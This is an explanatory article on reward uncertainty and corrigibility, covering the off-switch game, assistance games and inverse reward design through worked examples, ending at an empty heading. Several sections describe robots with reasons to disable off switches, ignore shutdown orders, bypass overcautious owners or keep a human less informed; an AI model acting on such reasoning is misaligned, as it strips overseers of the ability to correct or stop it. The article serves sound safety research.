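# Uncertainty about the objective as a source of deference and caution in AI agents

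## Fixed objectives, uncertain objectives and two kinds of caution

An AI agent has reward uncertainty when it does not know exactly what it should optimise. It holds a probability distribution over several possible objectives instead of one fixed objective. AI safety researchers have studied such agents since the mid-2010s because these agents seem to behave better than those with a fixed objective. They leave some decisions to people, including the decision to switch them off, and they avoid actions whose value they cannot judge. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an influential model of each effect. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has reason to leave its off switch working. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that steers around terrain its designer never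 thought about.

### Agents with a fixed objective

In AI textbooks, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Its reward function, or objective, assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. Some papers use "utility function" to mean much the same thing. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it picks the action with the highest expected reward, which is the sum of each possible outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of both Berkeley papers, calls the usual way of building AI on this theory the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest (Russell 2022, *If We Succeed*).

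Suppose a robot's reward function gives 10 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for everything else, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 9. Disabling it first is worth 10 minus any value lost to the detour, so the robot does better by disabling it if that loss is less than 1. This incentive, which Russell summarizes as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", arises without anyone programming in a survival instinct.

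The same calculation applies to almost any goal, which is why *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation among the instrumental goals, meaning subgoals that help with many different ends. The review allows for exceptions, especially where other agents react to the agent's goals. Telling the agent that its objective is mistaken doesn't help much. If it maximises one function and learns that its programmers meant another, it still has reason to stop them from installing the intended one, because the change scores badly by its current function.

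A fixed objective also makes the agent indifferent to whatever the objective leaves out. If the coffee robot's reward function does not include the vase in the hallway, the robot loses no reward by breaking it and will do so to save a second. Harm that the reward function neither rewards nor penalises is called a side effect. The standard example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. Russell thinks there is very little chance of writing a complete and correct reward function for a system once it leaves the laboratory.

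Two human habits, deference and conservatism, would help here. A new assistant shows deference when she finds a stack of old papers on her employer's desk and asks before throwing them out. She leaves the decision to someone else although she could act alone. A hungry hiker with nobody to ask shows conservatism when he walks past a mushroom that is probably fine but that he can't identify. He avoids an action whose value is doubtful, even though its expected value may be high.

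### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave an early formal treatment of the difficulty with off switches. A corrigible agent does not resist shutdown or correction by the people responsible for it. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function that leads an agent with a shutdown button to do its normal work unless someone presses the button, and then to stop. The same utility function should also keep the agent from preventing or provoking the press, and ensure that any machines it builds obey the button too.

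One proposal is to give the agent, if it is shut down, the reward it would have expected had nobody pressed the shutdown button, so that it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But such an agent also won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down.

Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, but they were sceptical. They imagined programmers who tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would probably resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. They called the example overly simplistic, and it does assume that the programmers made the agent uncertain about which drug to use but not about whether satisfaction was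 the right target. But reward uncertainty alone does not prevent programmers from making that mistake.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016), defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function. At the start, only the human knows this function. The robot has a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions the human might have, and it watches what she does. If she craves coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to bring her some rather than to crave coffee itself.

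The robot learns by Bayesian updating. After each observation, it raises the probability of the reward functions that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others.

The same paper has an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it rules out every value of θ above one third, and the remaining values average one sixth. A staple is then worth 5/6 in expectation, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and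 15 for 90 paperclips.

At that last step, the robot acts as it would if it knew for certain that θ was one sixth. The spread of possible values between zero and one third no longer affects what it does.

### An uncertain agent and its average

An agent that maximises expected reward and cannot learn anything further about its objective behaves exactly as if it had one fixed reward function, the average of the possible ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally for a robot that acts alone and gets no more evidence. They presented it as a simple extension of a result by Ramachandran and Amir. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper containing that earlier result, showed how to turn prior knowledge and an expert's observed actions into a probability distribution over reward functions.

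An example with two reward functions and two actions shows why. A robot takes the place of the assistant with the stack of papers. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case binning them is worth 10, and a 20% chance that its owner still needs them, in which case binning them is worth −20. Leaving them alone is worth 0 either way.

| Action | Papers are rubbish (80%) | Owner needs them (20%) | Average |
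|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the papers | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward for binning is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot bins the papers. A second robot, with no doubts and a fixed reward function that gives 4 for binning and 0 for leaving, does the same, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their behaviour. If the reward function Rᵢ has probability pᵢ, the expected reward of an action a is the sum of pᵢ × Rᵢ(a), which is also a reward function of a. The same is true of longer plans, since their rewards are sums too.

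Under this result, doubt can still change what an agent does, by changing the average reward function it maximises. A robot that was sure the papers were rubbish would bin them, and one that put the chance of their being needed at 40% would leave them, because the expected value of binning them is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. However, doubt alone can't produce a kind of behaviour that a fixed reward function could not. If the averaged function favours disabling an off switch, the uncertain agent has the same reason to disable it as an agent certain of that function.

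The agent has to be given either the ability to learn or a concern for something beyond the expectation, since the proof assumes it has neither.

### A chance to learn

Suppose the robot can ask its owner first without losing any value, and she answers truthfully. With probability 80% she tells it to go ahead, which is worth 10, and with probability 20% she tells it to leave the papers, which is worth 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 8, against 4 for binning the papers straight away. The difference of 4 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. For an agent that maximises expected value, information obtained without any loss never has negative value, since the agent can still do what it would have done without it. This assumes the agent responds sensibly to what it learns. In the office-supplies game, the robot can expect 50 without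 the human's demonstration and about 66.7 with it.

Here the uncertain robot and its averaged twin differ. For the twin, binning is worth 4 whatever the owner answers, and a policy of obeying her is worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so it has no reason to consult her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game on this difference, and they describe the robot's reason for leaving the switch alone as exactly analogous to the value of information. Russell likewise argues that averaging over the uncertainty is valid if nothing can resolve it, but invalid once more evidence about the true objective can be obtained.

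Real owners make mistakes, so the robot needs a model of how reliable their answers are. The usual model is a noisily rational human, who tends to pick the better option but errs more often when little is at stake. In the off-switch paper, the human allows an action worth U to her with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how noisy her choices are. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows, the probability that she allows the action approaches 1/2.

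Take β = 10 for the owner of the desk. If the papers are rubbish, she says "go ahead" about 73% of the time. If she needs them, she says it only 12% of the time, because wrongly saying "go ahead" would be worse for her than wrongly saying "stop". If she says "stop", Bayesian updating raises the robot's probability that she needs the papers from 20% to about 45%. The expected value of binning them falls from 4 to about −3.5, so the robot leaves them where they are. Asking is still worthwhile, but the gain from it shrinks from 4 to about 1.4. If she answered by tossing a coin, the gain would be zero. The original assistance game assumed a fully rational human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a way to solve such games that relaxes this assumption.

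### A dislike of risk

Uncertainty can also change the robot's choice without a human involved. Suppose the owner is away and the robot must decide alone, but it now judges each action by its worst case instead of its average. Binning the papers could be worth −20, while leaving them is worth 0 at worst, so the robot leaves them, showing the same kind of caution as the hiker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the averaging result when they designed the robot for inverse reward design. If it had maximised expected reward, it would have ignored all the uncertainty they had inferred, so they made it plan for the worst case.

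So the robot at the desk may spare the papers because it can ask its owner or because it avoids risk. The literature often attributes both behaviours to uncertainty about the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* says that uncertainty enables a robot to be risk-averse or ask for help. Russell derives from the assistance game both a robot's incentive to let people switch it off and its "minimally invasive" behaviour, the tendency not to disturb things whose value it doesn't know. But in the desk example, a robot indifferent to risk would ask if it could and bin the papers if it couldn't, while a robot that planned for the worst case would leave them even with nobody to ask. Deference and conservatism may therefore have different sources.

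## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent lets itself be stopped

The robot at the desk had reason to ask its owner before throwing away her papers. An off switch also lets her stop or allow the action, but a capable robot could disable the switch and throw the papers away anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to work out when a robot that wants only what the human wants would leave the switch working. The robot in the game maximises expected value and is not averse to risk, so any deference it shows must come from what it can learn from the human.

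### Three options for the robot

The robot is considering one action and moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait, leaving the switch within her reach. She then either presses the switch or lets the robot go ahead.

The action is worth U to the human, and any outcome in which the robot is switched off is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff. The human knows U, although she can't write down the utility function it comes from. The robot has only a probability distribution over U.

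| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the desk robot now thinks there is a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case binning them is worth 10, and a 30% chance that the owner needs them, in which case binning them is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she lets it go ahead when the papers are rubbish and presses the switch when they aren't. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

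The incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, here 7 − 1 = 6. In general,

incentive to wait = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, and E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs.

### A human who never errs

With a rational human, π(U) is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones, and the formula simplifies. Let G be the sum of the possible gains, each multiplied by its probability, and let L be the same sum for the possible losses, counted as a positive number. At the desk, G is 7 and L is 6. Acting at once is worth G − L, because the robot takes both the gains and the losses. Waiting is worth G, because the human blocks the bad actions. So waiting beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, and the incentive to wait is the smaller of the two.

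Neither G nor L can be negative, which gives Theorem 1 of the paper. With a rational human, the incentive to wait is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, however confident it is of one or the other. If it puts the chance that the papers are rubbish at 99%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the incentive to wait shrinks from 6 to 0.2.

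The theorem depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning shut the robot off 30% of the time, whether or not the papers mattered, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the robot would do better to act. A robot with a fixed, averaged reward treats its owner's presses like the lightning, while the uncertain robot treats a press as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that once the human's choice no longer depends on U, waiting can at best tie with the better of the other two options. Similarly, Soares and colleagues could at best make their agent indifferent to its shutdown button.

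### A human who sometimes errs

Now let the owner make the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of papers they are. When the papers are rubbish, she lets the robot bin them with probability 1 − e, and when she needs them, she mistakenly lets it bin them with probability e. Waiting is worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e.

If e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, this exceeds the 1 the robot gets by acting. So the robot will wait for the owner even if she is wrong almost half the time. Its tolerance for her errors shrinks quickly as it becomes more confident.

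| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never strictly prefers to wait |

At 99%, the robot will defer only to an owner who errs no more than about one time in fifty. The last row illustrates a corollary in the paper. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to avoid waiting if the owner is rational, but it won't wait if there is any chance that she will err. It acts if it is certain that the action is good, and if it is certain that the action is bad, it switches itself off instead of giving her the chance to approve it.

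A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has very poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a car to ignore an adult if it had too much confidence in its own judgement or too little in hers, so the quality of the result depends on how accurately the robot models the human.

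They also point out that the press of the switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

### Gaussian beliefs

The fixed error rate is a crude model of human mistakes. In their own analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisily rational human, with her noise parameter β. They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 then splits the incentive to wait into two terms:

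incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

C is the event that the human corrects the robot by overruling its best guess. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so a correction means pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so a correction means letting it go ahead. The second term, |μ| × Pr(C), is the robot's expected loss from corrections if, like the lightning, they had nothing to do with U.

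The first term is what the robot gains because the human's corrections depend on U. It equals the average slope of the human's policy, π′(U), times the variance of the robot's belief about U. The slope measures how much her chance of approving an action rises when the action is slightly better. A robot that is less certain about U therefore gains more from her judgement. If the average slope is zero or negative, meaning that better actions don't raise her chance of approving, the robot never gains by waiting. For a noisily rational human, the slope equals π(U) × (1 − π(U)) / β. This slope is small if her choices are very noisy, and also if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly, since the answer then tells it little.

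The formula follows from a standard identity for the Gaussian distribution, E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]. If μ is positive, subtracting the value of acting, μ, from both sides gives the two terms in the theorem.

The desk robot's 70/30 belief has a mean of 1 and a variance of 189. If the belief were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the human were rational, the first term would be about 5.47 and the second about 0.47. The incentive to wait would be about 5.0, compared with 6 for the original two-outcome belief.

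Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later found the exact point at which a robot with Gaussian beliefs stops waiting for a noisily rational human. It waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The proof for a positive mean starts from the incentive to wait, which is the expected value of −U / (e^(U/β) + 1). Factoring out an exponential shifts the bell curve left by σ²/(2β). The remaining expression takes opposite values at U and −U, so it averages to zero exactly when the shifted curve is centred at zero. The case of a negative mean follows by symmetry, because a robot that expects −1 has the same incentive to wait as one that expects 1. The only difference is that, if they don't wait, the first switches itself off and the second acts.

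If the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 189, the robot waits as long as the human's noise level, β, is below 94.5. At β = 94.5, the human approves an action worth 10 about 53% of the time and an action worth −20 about 45% of the time. So a very uncertain robot will defer to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than chance.

The Gaussian assumption matters more when the robot is confident. If there is a 99% chance that the papers are rubbish, the mean is 9.7 and the variance is 8.91, and under the Gaussian rule the robot waits only if β is below about 0.46. With the robot's two-outcome belief, the limit is about 2.6. Under a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the chance of any harm is about 0.06% instead of 1%, and most of that harm is much milder than −20. The Gaussian rule therefore underestimates the value of a human whose main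 use is to catch a rare disaster.

### Any belief and any pattern of errors

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the Gaussian assumption and the particular model of human noise. It represents a human who makes mistakes as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is sometimes the exact opposite of the true one. This covers every pattern of errors because the human can only press the switch or not press it, so a mistake always means choosing the other option.

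They show that the robot's decision then depends on five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, the average value of the action if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those two cases. The exact shape of the robot's belief makes no further difference. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × average loss.

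With a single error rate, this gives 7 − 13e for the desk robot again. (The last term of the theorem as printed has the wrong probability, but the proof has the right one.)

We can also separate the owner's two kinds of mistake in the formula. Let x be the probability that she stops the robot when the papers are rubbish, and y the probability that she lets it proceed when she needs them. Waiting is worth 7 − 7x − 6y, so it beats acting if the expected value lost when she blocks good actions, 7x, is less than the expected harm she prevents, 6 × (1 − y).

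If an owner approves everything without looking, x = 0 and y = 1. Waiting is then worth 1, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. If she instead blocks every harmful action but also 90% of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.7, and the robot does better by acting without her. On these numbers, the robot has a reason to bypass an overcautious owner but not a negligent one. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to err on the side of pressing the switch, although it happens only if the owner blocks more than 86% of the good actions.

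### The cost of too much uncertainty

Since uncertainty produces deference, a designer might want to make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a model in which a designer builds a robot for a customer she hasn't met. She knows how much customers vary, perhaps from market research, and the robot will receive a noisy signal of what its customer wants. She can make the robot more deferential by having it overestimate the noise in that signal.

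"The Off-Switch Game" finds that the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the true uncertainty, which is the amount left after a correct Bayesian update on the signal. Uncertainty beyond that point further strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful.

In the desk example, suppose the true chance that the papers are rubbish is 99% and the owner errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.7 on average and waiting 8.89. If the designer has made the robot believe the chance is only 70%, it calculates that waiting is worth 5.7 and acting 1, so it waits and loses 0.81 on average each time. The opposite mistake loses more here. If the true chance is 70% but the robot believes it is 99%, it acts and gets 1 on average instead of 5.7, a loss of 4.7.

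These figures show little loss from excess doubt, but they describe a robot with only one action to propose. With several, it also has to choose which one to propose. A robot that gives too little weight to the evidence will often propose the wrong one, and the human can only reject it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in value becomes steeper as the number of options grows. They expect incentives for oversight to be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex. They advise designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

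### When asking has a price

In the original game, the robot loses nothing by waiting. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that in practice a person has to listen to the proposal and think about it while the robot stands idle. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) The paper gives no figures, but the desk example shows the effect.

Suppose that each question reduces the owner's payoff by c, and that she never errs. With a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, waiting is worth 7 − c and acting is worth 1, so the robot asks if c is below 6. With a 99% chance, waiting is worth 9.9 − c and acting is worth 9.7, so the robot asks only if c is below 0.2. The incentive to wait equals the value of c below which the robot asks.

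Small losses from asking add up when a robot makes many decisions. Suppose it has a hundred separate jobs like the 99% case, and each question lowers its owner's payoff by 0.5. Asking every time gives her a total of 940. Never asking gives her 970, even though on average one of the hundred actions will lower her payoff by 20. The robot therefore stops asking. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, and they judge it so annoying as to be practically useless.

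A robot that doesn't ask may still stop if someone tells it to. The original game treats not asking and refusing to stop as one choice, since acting at once can mean either disabling the switch or going ahead without permission. Freedman and Gleave leave open whether a robot that acts without asking but obeys a direct order counts as corrigible. The difference matters for costly feedback because the calculation above gives the robot a reason to skip the question but no reason to disable the switch.

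In their example with repeated rounds, the robot actually disobeys. The game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot can propose either of two actions. In the first round it proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds to try the other. If the second action has the desk robot's odds and the robot can repeat it every round, staying on is worth 0.7 × 10 × 99 = 693, and shutting down is worth 0. So the robot stays on, sits out the rest of the first round, and proposes the second action in the next.

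Freedman and Gleave repair this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot down. The robot can then infer from an order to shut down that nothing else it could do is worth staying on for, so it has no reason to disobey. But this relies on the human choosing the right reply, and she is more likely to make mistakes when judging long plans. They suggest that she approve only plans in which the robot checks with her before every small action. That makes each judgement easier but greatly increases the number of questions, which brings back the burden of asking. They are somewhat reassured that when their robots fail, they mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

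*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) takes a version of the game in which the robot first has to learn what the human wants, and adds a penalty for each message. The human sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as whether she prefers a risotto with more butter or one with less. The robot estimates her utility function from the list and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Without the penalty, a robot that is certain of her utility function is indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational human, as in the last row of the table of error rates. With the penalty, that robot never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes, because deferring requires one more message.

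Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it and let several learning methods choose. One method kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three others that tracked their uncertainty did defer, with similar results. The first method's result follows from the theory, since a robot that treats its estimate as certain and knows that the human is noisy can't gain from asking, but it shows that a design choice that seems purely technical can remove the incentive to defer. They conclude that designers should avoid learning methods with no measure of uncertainty, though they count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch.

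A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds an explicit shutdown instruction to the human's message. The robot can then defer, block its own shutdown, or cause it.

### When the human doesn't know everything

The human in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth, so the robot has no relevant information that she lacks. This is a strong assumption for advanced AI systems, which may have more sensors or work through far more material than any person could. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. The two still share the same payoff, the human is rational, and asking her carries no penalty.

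Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or decline to run it, but it can't tell her which kind it is.

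| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

These are the payoffs for running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on a version 2.0 computer only fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. If the woman has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, the average is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely combinations, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

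The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. When asked, the woman still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four payoffs are now 3 and −1 for legacy code and 0 and 5 for modern code, which average 7/4. A rational human and an assistant that shares her payoff therefore do best if the assistant runs the code without asking her half the time. If it asked about legacy code, she would wrongly refuse on version 1.0, because she couldn't rule out that the code was modern.

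The problem disappears if the assistant can describe the code to her. She would then approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and always asking would again be the best policy. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that some optimal policy has the assistant always ask if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows, as in the original off-switch game. They also prove that some optimal policy has it never ask if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows.

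In the File Deletion Game, the assistant knows exactly how much the woman values each outcome, but it doesn't know which version she has. It still asks about modern code, as the desk robot asks about the papers, because the human has information it needs. In this model, uncertainty about the objective is only one reason an assistant might know less than the human about what an action is worth. Uncertainty about ordinary facts produces deference in the same way.

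Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less when the human knows more or when the assistant knows less. In one variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the woman can see only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2. The best policy is for the assistant to ask every time and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which yields an average of 1. If she then learns the full version number and the assistant still asks every time, she can also agree on version 1.1, which raises the average to 7/6. But the average rises further, to 4/3, if the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which she agrees to on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Giving her better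 information has therefore halved how often the assistant defers to her.

In the example with a less informed assistant, the assistant can try to fix bugs in a human's code. The human is equally likely to be a novice or an expert programmer, and her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Trying to fix them is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively if she is a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 if she is an expert. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart does best by asking her when there are few or some bugs and acting alone when there are many, which gives an average value of 11/6. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it does best by asking only when there are few. The average then falls to 5/3, and the assistant asks a third of the time instead of two thirds.

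Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant sees one of three signals. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can choose between two messages, it waits only after two of the signals, and the games can be designed to make those two arbitrarily rare. With three messages, it can report exactly which signal it saw, and always waiting is optimal again. The average payoff rises at each step, from 7.5 to 9.75 to 10.25.

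This happens because new information or a new message lets the two players run the action in a combination of circumstances they couldn't pick out before. The payoff doesn't reward waiting for its own sake, so the best new combination may require the assistant to wait more often or less often. Waiting can also act as a message. When the assistant asks about the files, a woman who knows its policy can infer that the code is modern. But such inferences can't be the whole explanation, because giving the human more information or the assistant less can also reduce deference when the human draws no conclusions from being asked. Better information for such a human can even lower the shared payoff, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

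These games are small and carefully constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. A reader could also fairly ask what is wrong with an assistant that bypasses a human only when doing so raises her expected payoff. They reply that a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, in which case a policy that is optimal under that function removes her chance to object in some cases where she would want it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives the agent a separate utility term for deference that ranks above its task reward, so the agent has a reason to defer even when deferring doesn't increase that reward.

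### More than one robot

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the off-switch game to several agents. Agrawal and colleagues then asked whether agents that each defer when alone still defer when they work together. In their main example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second.

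Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other agent's to be worth −0.48, each with a variance of 1, and the manager is noisily rational with β = 1. Under the Gaussian rule, an agent on its own waits if the mean is at most 1/2. Each agent would therefore wait, but only narrowly, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48.

When the two agents are paired, both launch without asking. If the second agent is going to launch anyway, the first expects −0.10 from launching too, −0.18 from waiting and −0.48 from scrapping its campaign. If the first agent waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent thinks is the worst outcome. The second agent reasons the same way, and both launching is the only pair of choices where neither agent expects to do better by changing only its own choice.

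Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. They report that it does happen under a range of other rules for combining values, so they regard the additive case as the exception. The result in the advertising example, however, depends heavily on the agents' disagreement. Each knows that the other rates its own campaign more highly, and neither treats that as evidence that it might be wrong.

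## Inverse reward design: why an uncertain agent avoids unfamiliar terrain

The desk robot that planned for the worst case was given a probability that the papers were rubbish. A real robot often has only a reward function that someone wrote, and has to derive its uncertainty from that. Inverse reward design is a method for inferring from the function what else its designer might have meant. Combined with worst-case planning, it gives the robot a reason to avoid things the designer never considered, even when it can't ask her about them.

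Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the method with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, writes a reward function for those, and checks that the robot behaves well there. The robot then operates somewhere with lava. Alice never chose a reward for lava, so the value her function gives it is accidental, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

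The reward function Alice wrote is a proxy for the true one she has in mind. In inverse reward design, the robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true function, given the environments Alice was thinking of when she wrote it. She would have corrected a robot that kept driving across the lawn, so the proxy is good evidence about grass. It is no evidence about lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way in training whatever she thought of lava. Similarly, people who hear that some of the apples are red conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

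### What the proxy reveals

The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature. A route with feature counts φ is worth w·φ, the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

Suppose Alice writes the proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows her proxy there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that, if her true weights are w*, the probability that she writes w̃ is

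P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃).

The designer is therefore more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her true reward function. Here β measures her competence. A designer with β = 0 writes proxies at random, and one with a very large β almost always writes one of the best. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a larger β meant a human who made more mistakes.

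Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after seeing the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃′) over every proxy Alice could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the feature counts each proxy would have produced.

In an example training environment, two routes lead to the target. One takes four steps and crosses two grass cells, and the other takes six steps, all on dirt. Each step is worth −1. The robot considers it equally likely that Alice wants to deduct a further 3 for each grass cell or that she doesn't mind grass at all. Under her proxy reward, the robot takes the dirt route.

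| | Dirt route | Grass route |
|---|---|---|
| She minds grass | −6 | −10 |
| She doesn't mind grass | −6 | −4 |

Suppose half of the proxies she could have written lead to each route, and β = 1. If she minds grass, the probability that she writes a proxy leading to the dirt route is 1 / (1 + e^(−4)), or about 98%. If she doesn't, it is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. The robot therefore raises its probability that she minds grass from 50% to 89%. With a less competent designer, at β = 0.25, it raises it only to 66%.

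The example also shows why Z(w) is needed. The dirt route is worth −6 in both rows, so exp(β × w·φ̃) is the same for both, and without the division by Z(w) the robot would learn nothing. The division lets it learn about grass by comparing the behaviour Alice got with the behaviour she could have got.

Suppose the robot also considers three possible weights for lava, −10, 0 and +10, each with a prior probability of one third. Neither training route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero throughout the formula, including in Z(w). After seeing the proxy, the robot still gives each lava weight a probability of one third.

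### Two approximations

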